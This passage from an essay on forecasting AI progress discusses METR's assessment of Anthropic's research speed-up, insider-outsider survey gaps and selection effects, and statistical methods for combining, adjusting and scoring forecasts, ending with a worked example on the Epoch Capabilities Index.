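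Mowshowitz argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the idea that its progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who looks only at released models can still argue for that idea. An outside forecaster could therefore have built a sensible model and still got the current rate of progress wrong, because the best evidence about it was inside the company.

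Mowshowitz also thinks outsiders should have been less surprised. People inside the labs had been saying loudly that progress was fast. About six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, while Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI timelines from outside the company, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. One difficulty is that people at AI companies would probably have sounded excited anyway, so their excitement is weak evidence even when it is justified.

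### Just under two

In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. METR later read the private version. Brinsa reports that this version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low but still considered a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

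Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the fastest pace it had sustained before AI contributed much to research, so the small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought the company had already crossed it.

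Here an outside group could compare the private figures with the public statement, and the public statement was more cautious. Anyone who discounted it for hype, as people often do with AI companies' statements, would have ended up further from METR's estimate.

Anthropic had also played down AI's contribution when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview earlier in the year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's statement that it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, but called this the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". The explanation fits METR's view that other factors probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, but outsiders can't check either it or the 80% figure.

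### Feeling faster

People who use AI in their work can misjudge how much it helps them. In early 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers work on real tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

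METR described the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting, so the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The developers' misjudgment may still be relevant, because its cause remains. A developer who finishes a task in two hours with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it. With practice, developers can get very good at using AI without getting any better at judging how much time it saves.

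METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. The results pointed to a small speed-up, but by February 2026 METR had concluded that they were unreliable. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

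A newer study design does not require anyone to give up AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

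This compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. If Opus 4.6 already made someone 1.5 times as fast on this task, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. The pilot also used only one task, and a script's running time is much easier to measure than the quality of a research idea.

Anthropic's employees report far larger effects. In one survey they reported an average fourfold productivity gain, and in informal polls in October they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. They voted in the polls with emoji on Slack, so they could see their colleagues' answers before voting. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Redwood Research raised similar doubts about the fourfold figure in *If Mythos actually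 made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and asked how Anthropic had worded the question and how long people had spent answering it.

One crude correction is to assume that Anthropic's staff overestimate AI's help by the same factor as the developers did in 2025. Those developers thought tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI when they took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing 12 by 1.5 gives 8, which is still very large. But nobody knows whether the same correction applies to different people with much better tools.

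A twelvefold gain for researchers could be compatible with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra points out that progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms. If each normally supplies half of that progress and growth in compute doesn't change, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.

Finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' work. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so tripling the rate of discovery requires 3² = 9 times as much work from researchers. Diminishing returns raise her estimate to about 10, though she calls it very uncertain. If researchers' work counted for two thirds instead of half, tripling the rate would take about 5 times as much work (3^1.5), and if it counted for one third, 27 times as much (3³). The agreement between Cotra's 10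 and the staff's 12 is therefore not strong confirmation of either.

### Who joins, and what they own

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions. Most of the results below come from *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). The sample sizes and the average shares of working time come from a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

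| Answer | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% of workers' time | 75% |

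Working at Anthropic could plausibly change someone's mind about AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Individual employees also produced more as they adopted new AI tools. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Most Americans lack this direct experience, but Anthropic is an unusual company and may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will change others.

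Self-selection probably helped make older expert predictions too early, and it could also produce much of this gap. The staff's 91% is equivalent to odds of about 10 to 1, and the public's 39% to about 0.64 to 1. For selection from the general public to explain the whole difference, people who expect a Nobel-level discovery would have to be 16 times as likely to end up on the staff as people who don't. That factor seems too large, but Anthropic doesn't hire from the general public. If 70% of its potential recruits already expected such a discovery, a factor of about four would be enough.

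Selection affects the comparison group as well. A researcher who expects AGI soon may leave a university for an AI company, and the colleagues who remain will be more sceptical on average even if none of them has learned anything new. Outside experts are therefore not a neutral sample for measuring insiders' bias.

Staff and the public largely agreed on what AI could already do. If secret models were the main reason for the staff's optimism, one might expect them to rate AI's present abilities much higher than the public did. The survey is therefore some evidence against that explanation. However, the staff may have answered with released models in mind, or their private knowledge may concern how fast AI is improving rather than how good it is now.

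The two groups also made the same connection between AI doing more of their own work and higher unemployment. According to the Korean summary, the researchers took this to mean that the groups differ in their experience of AI rather than in their theories of the labour market. That may be right, but people who reason the same way about unemployment can still differ in temperament, and more hopeful people may be more likely to become insiders.

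Insiders also have a financial reason for optimism. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity and now worth $1 trillion on the stock market. Employees who own shares gain if investors expect AI to do most office work soon. They have little to gain from exaggerating in a staff survey, so owning shares probably affects their answers by making an optimistic view more comfortable to hold. An executive raising money for data centres has a more direct incentive to exaggerate, because investors will pay more for a company whose products may replace office workers in five years rather than thirty.

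Fear of a catastrophe and financial interest can both bias insiders towards early dates. A job at an AI company makes more sense to someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe if the danger is fairly close, and to someone who joined for the shares if profits are expected fairly soon. If colleagues with these different motives agree on 2028, their agreement will look more independent than it is, especially if they read the same internal messages.

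Companies also have reasons to be cautious. A company that says AI is about to take over its research may attract regulators and show rivals what is possible. It may also trigger its own safety rules, and once it has gone public, investors can sue over misleading promises. These pressures can coexist with the hype because they mostly apply to different statements. An executive can benefit from talking about how powerful AI will be in 2030 but have good reasons to say little about how much it speeds up research today.

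### Telling information from selection

The best test would be to show the private data to people who did not choose to work at an AI company and record their forecasts before and after. METR's assessment came close, and its evaluators ended up nearer to the insiders' view than they had started. But METR attracts people who already take rapid AI progress seriously. It would be more informative to show the redacted pages to economists who expect little change before 2045. If several of them then expected AGI in 2028, it would be hard to attribute the insiders' view to selection.

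Anthropic could learn more from its own staff by asking the survey's questions on an employee's first day and again a year later. If 91% of new employees already expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, selection would explain most of the result. If 60% did and the figure rose to 91% after a year, working there must have changed people's minds, though perhaps through conformity rather than evidence. Comparing staff who work with unreleased models with those who don't would help to separate the effects of conformity and evidence, at least until the two groups discussed what they had seen.

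Comparing forecasts on different kinds of question could also show whether insiders' optimism comes from better information or from temperament. If insiders have better information, they should beat outsiders at predicting the next model's scores but have much less of an advantage at predicting how quickly hospitals will adopt AI. If they are just as optimistic about hospitals, where they have no private data, their optimism more likely comes from temperament.

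Companies could make part of this test public without revealing much. OpenAI has already published some of its agents' success rates on internal tasks, and Anthropic has shown METR a forecast of future models' metrics. Anthropic could give its next forecast to an outside group before training finishes and publish it a year after the model's release. By then the details would be less useful to rivals, and anyone could compare the forecast with the trend line.

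## How to combine judgment and models

A forecaster who has both an expert's forecast and a trend line can combine them. Statisticians have studied how to merge forecasts since the 1960s, mostly with data on sales, economies and airline traffic. Their results need some care when applied to AI, because people forecasting AI share much of their evidence and have few outcomes to learn from.

### Why an average can beat both forecasts

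In 1969 the economists Bates and Granger combined forecasts from two statistical models of how many miles airline passengers would fly in each month of 1953. The average squared error was 196 for one model and 188 for the other. Averaging the two forecasts cut it to 150 (figures reprinted in Liu and Vasnev, 2026, *Corrected Forecast Combinations*).

Averaging forecasts helps most when they are wrong in opposite directions. In July one forecast was too high by 24 and the other too low by 10, so their average was too high by only 7. In March both were too low, by 18 and 24, so their average was too low by 21, which was worse than the better forecast.

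Suppose two forecasts of an AI milestone's date are unbiased, meaning that neither tends to be early or late. Let s₁ and s₂ be their typical errors in years, and let r be the correlation between the errors. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second gets the rest, the average squared error of the combination is

w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s₁s₂.

The weight on the first forecast that makes this as small as possible is

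w₁ = (s₂² − r·s₁s₂)/(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂).

The table applies the formula to forecasts with typical errors of 4 and 6 years.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the better forecast | Error with that weight | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 3.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.5 | 86% | 3.9 years | 4.4 years |
| 0.67 | 100% | 4.0 years | 4.6 years |

With a correlation of 0.5, adding the worse forecast improves on the better one by less than a month, and weighting the two equally does worse than using the better one alone. At a correlation of two thirds, the worse forecast adds nothing. Above that, the formula gives it a negative weight, which would require excellent data to justify using.

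Adding more forecasters doesn't solve the problem. If many forecasts are equally accurate and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred is slightly less accurate than the average of two independent ones. Sarma and colleagues make a popular argument about AGI. They observe that surveys, prediction platforms and compute models have all moved to earlier dates, and they think this agreement across independent methods strengthens the signal. It does so only to the extent that the methods are independent, and their forecasts all shifted in response to the same few AI systems.

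Averaging also can't remove an error that all the forecasts share. For example, averaging the long-run trend in METR's time horizons with Cotra's January forecast gives a time horizon of about 22 hours for the end of 2026, far below the working week that METR estimated in November.

Recent errors can help correct a bias that forecasters share. In the 1953 data, when the averaged forecast was too low one month, it tended to be too low the next month as well. Liu and Vasnev added half of each month's error to the next month's forecast, which cut the average squared error from 150 to 103, a bigger improvement than averaging had made. They found that a correction of about half also worked well in a long-running survey of American economic forecasters, but the benefit largely disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead. By that rule, someone whose benchmark forecasts were 10 points too low last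 quarter would add about 5 points to the next one, but the same error would be a poor reason to change a forecast for 2035.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A plain average of forecasts often does better than the formula's approach of weighting each source by its past accuracy. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, and *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces it through fifty years of research. In a forecasting contest with 100,000 data series, an equal-weight average came third on the yearly series. Newer methods have not clearly done better than plain averages. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trained a neural network to combine two types of forecast, and the network beat their equal-weight average in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset.

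Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, explain why. The formula gives the best weight only if the forecaster knows the typical errors and their correlation. Forecasters have to estimate these from past results, and a mistaken estimate adds an error of its own. In the simplest case, where the estimated weight is unrelated to the forecasts themselves, the addition to the average squared error is

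(variance of the weight) × (variance of the gap between the two forecasts).

In the example with errors of 4 and 6 years and no correlation, the best weight for the more accurate source is 69%, 19 points from an equal split. An estimated weight beats an equal split only if it typically misses the best weight by less than 19 points. By a rough calculation, that takes about six past errors from each source, or about twenty if the sources are closer in quality, with errors of 4 and 5 years. Estimating the correlation as well takes more, and there are no past errors for the date of AGI.

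When forecasters do estimate weights, Claeskens and colleagues support earlier advice to base them on each source's accuracy and ignore correlations between sources, because estimates of those correlations are so unreliable. But a forecaster can often see, without calculating anything, that two sources share evidence. The AI Futures Project's three methods for dating the automated coder all use the same projection of computing power, so they should count as closer to one source than three. A reasonable approach is to average related forecasts first and then give each group equal weight.

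The forecaster still has to decide which forecasts to average. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure that drops any method less accurate than a simple benchmark and avoids pairing methods whose errors are highly correlated. They also recommend mixing types of forecast, such as statistical models and human judgment, to make the errors more varied. That variety is the best theoretical reason to combine insiders with models. An insider may be wrong because they are enthusiastic about a project, while a trend line may be wrong because the trend changes, and there is no obvious reason for those errors to coincide.

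### Averaging probabilities

Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 60%, 85% and 40%. The plain average is 62%. The main alternative is to average the log-odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. The odds here are 1.5, 5.67 and 0.67. Their product is 5.67, and its cube root is 1.78, which converts back to a probability of 1.78/2.78, or 64%.

The two methods nearly agree here, but they can differ a lot when some probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give an event 1% and 10%. The plain average is 5.5%, while averaging log-odds gives 3.2%. One overconfident forecaster can also dominate an average of log-odds. If two people say 50% and a third says 0.01%, averaging log-odds gives about 4%, compared with 33% for the plain average and 50% for the median.

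The better choice depends on why the forecasters disagree. Someone who thinks one of the two experts is right, but has no idea which, should believe 5.5%, because 1% and 10% are equally likely to be the right answer. This reasoning suits explicit models with incompatible assumptions. If each expert has weighed all the available evidence and they differ only in how they interpret it, averaging log-odds is a common choice. Epoch AI followed this distinction in its review of AGI forecasts, averaging probabilities for models and log-odds for people.

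### When to go further than the average

The correct combined forecast is sometimes more extreme than any of the individual forecasts. Suppose a coin comes up heads with some unknown frequency, and every frequency from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Two experts each see one flip, and both see heads. Each should now think the next flip has a 2/3 chance of heads. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the correct combined forecast depends on whether they saw the same flip. If they did, it is 2/3. If they saw separate flips, the coin has come up heads twice, and *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives the answer as 3/4. Averaging the two forecasts would still give 2/3.

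Forecasters call this adjustment extremizing. It should move the average away from the prior, the probability that a sensible person would have given before seeing any of the experts' evidence. People often describe it as moving the average away from 50%, which is the same thing in the coin example because the prior there is 50%. For rare events, the two adjustments can go in opposite directions.

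Suppose the prior for some breakthrough is 5%, and two experts with entirely separate evidence each arrive at 20%. Each expert's evidence has multiplied the odds by 4.75, from 1/19 to 1/4. Applying both pieces of evidence gives odds of 4.75²/19, or about 1.19, a probability of 54%. Pushing the experts' average away from 50% would lower it below 20%, even though their combined evidence supports 54%.

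*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that the right amount of extremizing grows smoothly as forecasters' information overlaps less. Forecasts from people who work closely together need only be averaged. By that standard, most public AGI forecasts need little or no extremizing, since the forecasters read the same charts and scenarios, as well as one another's work. The case for extremizing would be stronger if a chip analyst, a hospital manager and a researcher with access to an unreleased model all raised their probability of the same event for different reasons.

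### Adjusting a model's answer by hand

Most companies that forecast demand for their products start with a computer forecast and let staff change it. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues examined more than 60,000 such forecasts from four supply-chain companies in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009). In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecasts worse. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that staff were too optimistic when they made them.

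A plausible explanation is that people need a good reason to make a large change, such as a sales promotion missing from the computer's forecast, but may make a small one because the number looks slightly wrong. Moving an AI timelines model's median from March 2030 to June 2030 because it feels right probably adds noise, whereas moving it by two years because the model leaves out a new law at least has a reason that others can check.

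The bias towards raising forecasts may not carry over to AI. People who forecast sales for their own company have reasons to hope for high numbers, whereas forecasts of AI benchmarks made in 2021 and 2022 were mostly too low. Demand planners also learn the outcome every month, so their employer can find out whose changes make the forecasts more accurate. Nobody can do that yet for changes to AGI forecasts.

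The AI Futures forecasters list their reasons when they depart from their model. Lifland and colleagues report that in August 2026, the model with Brendan Halstead's settings gave a 70% chance that an automated coder would arrive by January 2030. Halstead lowered this to 60%. One of his reasons was that AI systems' poor judgment or unreliable goals might hold back coding even as their technical skill improved. Another was "other unknown unknowns", and Lifland also allowed for undiscovered mistakes.

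Unknown mistakes in a model are a weaker reason for choosing a later date than a specific obstacle. They could make the model's forecast too late as easily as too early, so on their own they justify a wider range of dates. Lifland had some evidence for moving later, because he had also chosen a later date than the original AI 2027 model gave, and by August he thought his date looked better. Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic pointed to faster progress than the newer model had predicted.

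Halstead's change from 70% to 60% is at least easy to score. Under a logarithmic rule, it lowers his score by 0.22 bits if the automated coder arrives by January 2030 and raises it by 0.42 bits if it doesn't. The change therefore improves his expected score if the true chance is below about 65%.

### An insider's statement as evidence

It is better to treat a public statement from an AI company as evidence than to average it with other forecasts, because it often comes without a probability and the speaker may have reasons to make it whether or not it is true. This means asking how much more likely the speaker would be to make the statement if it were true than if it were false.

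Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is close to automating its own research, and then an executive says that it is. If executives would say this 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the probability becomes

(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18/0.66 ≈ 27%.

The calculation is quicker with odds. The starting odds are 1 to 4, the statement multiplies them by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the new odds of 1.5 to 4 again give a probability of 27%. The strength of the evidence depends on that ratio. Although the executive would nearly always make the statement if it were true, it is weak evidence because the executive would also often make it if it were false.

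With the same starting belief of 20%, other events would have quite different effects:

| What happens | Chance if true | Chance if false | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executive makes the statement | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| The executive has the chance to make it but doesn't | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| Three executives make it, with unrelated reasons | 73% | 22% | 46% |
| The company tells regulators something it would rather not admit | 50% | 5% | 71% |

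The percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. When people expect to hear a claim anyway, its absence can be more informative than its presence. An awkward admission can be strong evidence even if companies usually keep quiet, because they would almost never make it falsely.

The 46% in the third row holds only if each executive has an independent chance of speaking falsely. If all three work from the same briefing, the second and third statements add almost nothing and the answer stays near 27%. A forecaster who has already counted a company's published data should not count its executive's summary of that data as new evidence.

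Estimating how likely someone is to make a false statement is hard, but a record of their past statements helps. If an executive has announced a breakthrough before each of the last six product launches and only two of those breakthroughs were real, the next announcement deserves little weight.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make their own forecasts. In early 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, on 99 questions about politics, business, technology and other subjects. It had chosen the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on these 99 couldn't get a bot onto the team. The professionals won by 1.25 points a question, which means they gave the actual outcomes only about 1% more probability than the bots did. A lead that small could be due to chance. In a comparison in the second quarter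 of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, equivalent to about 22% more probability.

Individual bots did less well, and nine of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot on a combined leaderboard. The best two bots together beat the best one alone, but the benefit of adding bots stopped at around ten, and larger teams did worse. Under combination theory, the likely reasons are that larger teams include weaker bots and that many bots rely on the same underlying models. In a survey, the ten highest-placed outside teams that replied were all using recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. The maker of the best open-source bot had added Elon Musk's Grok partly because its errors were less correlated with those of the other models.

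AI forecasts are also cheap. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes and cost $8 to produce an estimate of 7%, with 212 sources. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could be wrong, and we won't know for 14 years.

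A long-range AGI forecast has the same problem. Astral Codex Ten says these systems have been tested heavily on questions about elections and wars in the coming year, but much less on long-term or very unusual events. The systems gave a 1% to 2.2% chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, verified by monitoring data centres. Astral Codex Ten, which supports such a treaty, set the estimates aside as outside the range of questions the systems were probably good at. The objection is fair, but people should be suspicious when they raise it only against forecasts they dislike.

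Anyone who asks an AI system to forecast AI progress should check whether its instructions favor the status quo. Metaculus, for example, tells its own bots in a standard prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible advice for questions about elections and treaties, but the main mistake human forecasters made on AI benchmarks in 2022 was expecting too little change.

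AI systems are probably most useful for finding inconsistencies in forecasts. Grace's surveys produced dates 17 years apart depending on whether respondents had to give a year or a probability. A forecaster can try both versions on an AI system, with a dozen definitions of AGI, and see in an hour how much a forecast depends on the wording. The resulting dates should count as a single source that overlaps heavily with published opinion, because the systems learn from it and search it.

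### How two groups weigh their models

Eight Epoch AI staff members assigned weights to five timeline models, and Epoch used the average weights to combine the models' forecasts. The combined forecast gave a 27% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median of 2089. A separate combination of five judgment-based forecasts gave a 57% chance by 2050 and a median of 2045.

The weights mattered a great deal. One staff member gave Cotra's Bio Anchors a weight of 83%, and another gave it 14%. Applied to the models' published probabilities for 2050, the first person's weights give about 41% and the second person's about 16%. Epoch AI warned that the method of averaging could matter even more than the weights. For 2050 it seems to matter less, since switching from probabilities to log-odds with the staff's average weights lowers the result only from about 29% to 24%. (Epoch AI's own 27% differs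 slightly because it fitted a smooth curve to each model.)

Averaging the two medians, which gives 2067, would count some of the evidence twice, because the judgmental forecasters had often read the models, and Cotra contributed both a model and a personal forecast that updated it. The forecasts also used different definitions of transformative AI and AGI, as Epoch AI acknowledged, so part of the gap between the medians may come from those definitions.

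The AI Futures forecasters estimate what an automated coder requires in three ways, using coding uplift, METR's time horizon and revenue, and each forecaster chooses how to weight them. According to Lifland and colleagues, the forecasters give coding uplift the most weight because they can say more clearly how much uplift an automated coder would bring. METR's time horizon is easier to measure, but it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Revenue depends on many things besides coding ability, such as how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers.

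These are good reasons, and other people can argue with them. The forecasters also tried not to look at the resulting dates while choosing their inputs, which helps protect against adjusting a model until it gives the expected answer, though they disclose that Lifland saw the results of a simpler version before setting his inputs for uplift. The main weakness is that their forecasts were not fully independent. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months for uplift instead of about three and a half partly because he was deferring to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. This may well have improved his own forecast, but it made averaging it with Lifland's less useful.

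### One question from start to finish

A forecaster can apply these ideas together to a question that will be answered fairly soon, such as how far the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise by the end of 2027. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 held the record with 174 points. It is safer to ask whether the best model listed on 31 December 2027 will be at least 21 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on that day's list than whether any model will reach 195, because Epoch AI sometimes revises old scores by several points.

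The next step is to extend the trend before asking anyone's opinion. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, it would rise 16 points by the deadline, short of the 21 needed.

Then the forecaster varies the inputs. From January to November 2026 the record rose from 154 to 174, or 24 points a year, and that pace would add 27 points. Wang and colleagues recommend combining slower and faster-adapting forecasts when a trend may have changed, so the forecaster keeps both rates. Cotra's trend-based forecast for 2026 was 5 points too low, so a typical error of 6 points seems reasonable over a slightly longer period. If errors follow a normal curve, the chance of reaching the target is 20% at the slower rate and 84% at the faster one. Because the rates are rival assumptions, the forecaster averages the two probabilities and gets 52%.

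Now suppose a leading company announces a three-month pause in training. The forecaster thinks this will take two points off the gain, since rivals will continue, and the probability falls to 43%. The forecaster records the reason for the adjustment and its size. A vague feeling that progress must slow soon would not justify a change.

The next step is to average the forecaster's 43% with other forecasts, here 60% from a practitioner and 45% from an AI forecasting system. The result is 49%, whether the average uses probabilities or log-odds. Extremizing it isn't justified, because all three forecasts draw on the same index. If the practitioner had used the next model before its release, their 60% would deserve more weight for a deadline a few months away, but most of that advantage would be gone for a deadline in 2035. By then, the difference between 14 and 24 points a year would also add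 up to about 90 points, so a better estimate of the typical error would hardly help.

Finally, the forecaster writes down all three probabilities with the date: 52% from the trend, 43% after the adjustment and 49% after hearing from others. If the target is reached, their Brier scores will be 0.23, 0.32 and 0.26, where lower is better. If it isn't, they will be 0.27, 0.18 and 0.24. One result isn't enough to tell which step helped, but a few dozen questions about different parts of AI could show whether the adjustments improved the forecasts and whether the practitioner should have had more than a third of the weight.
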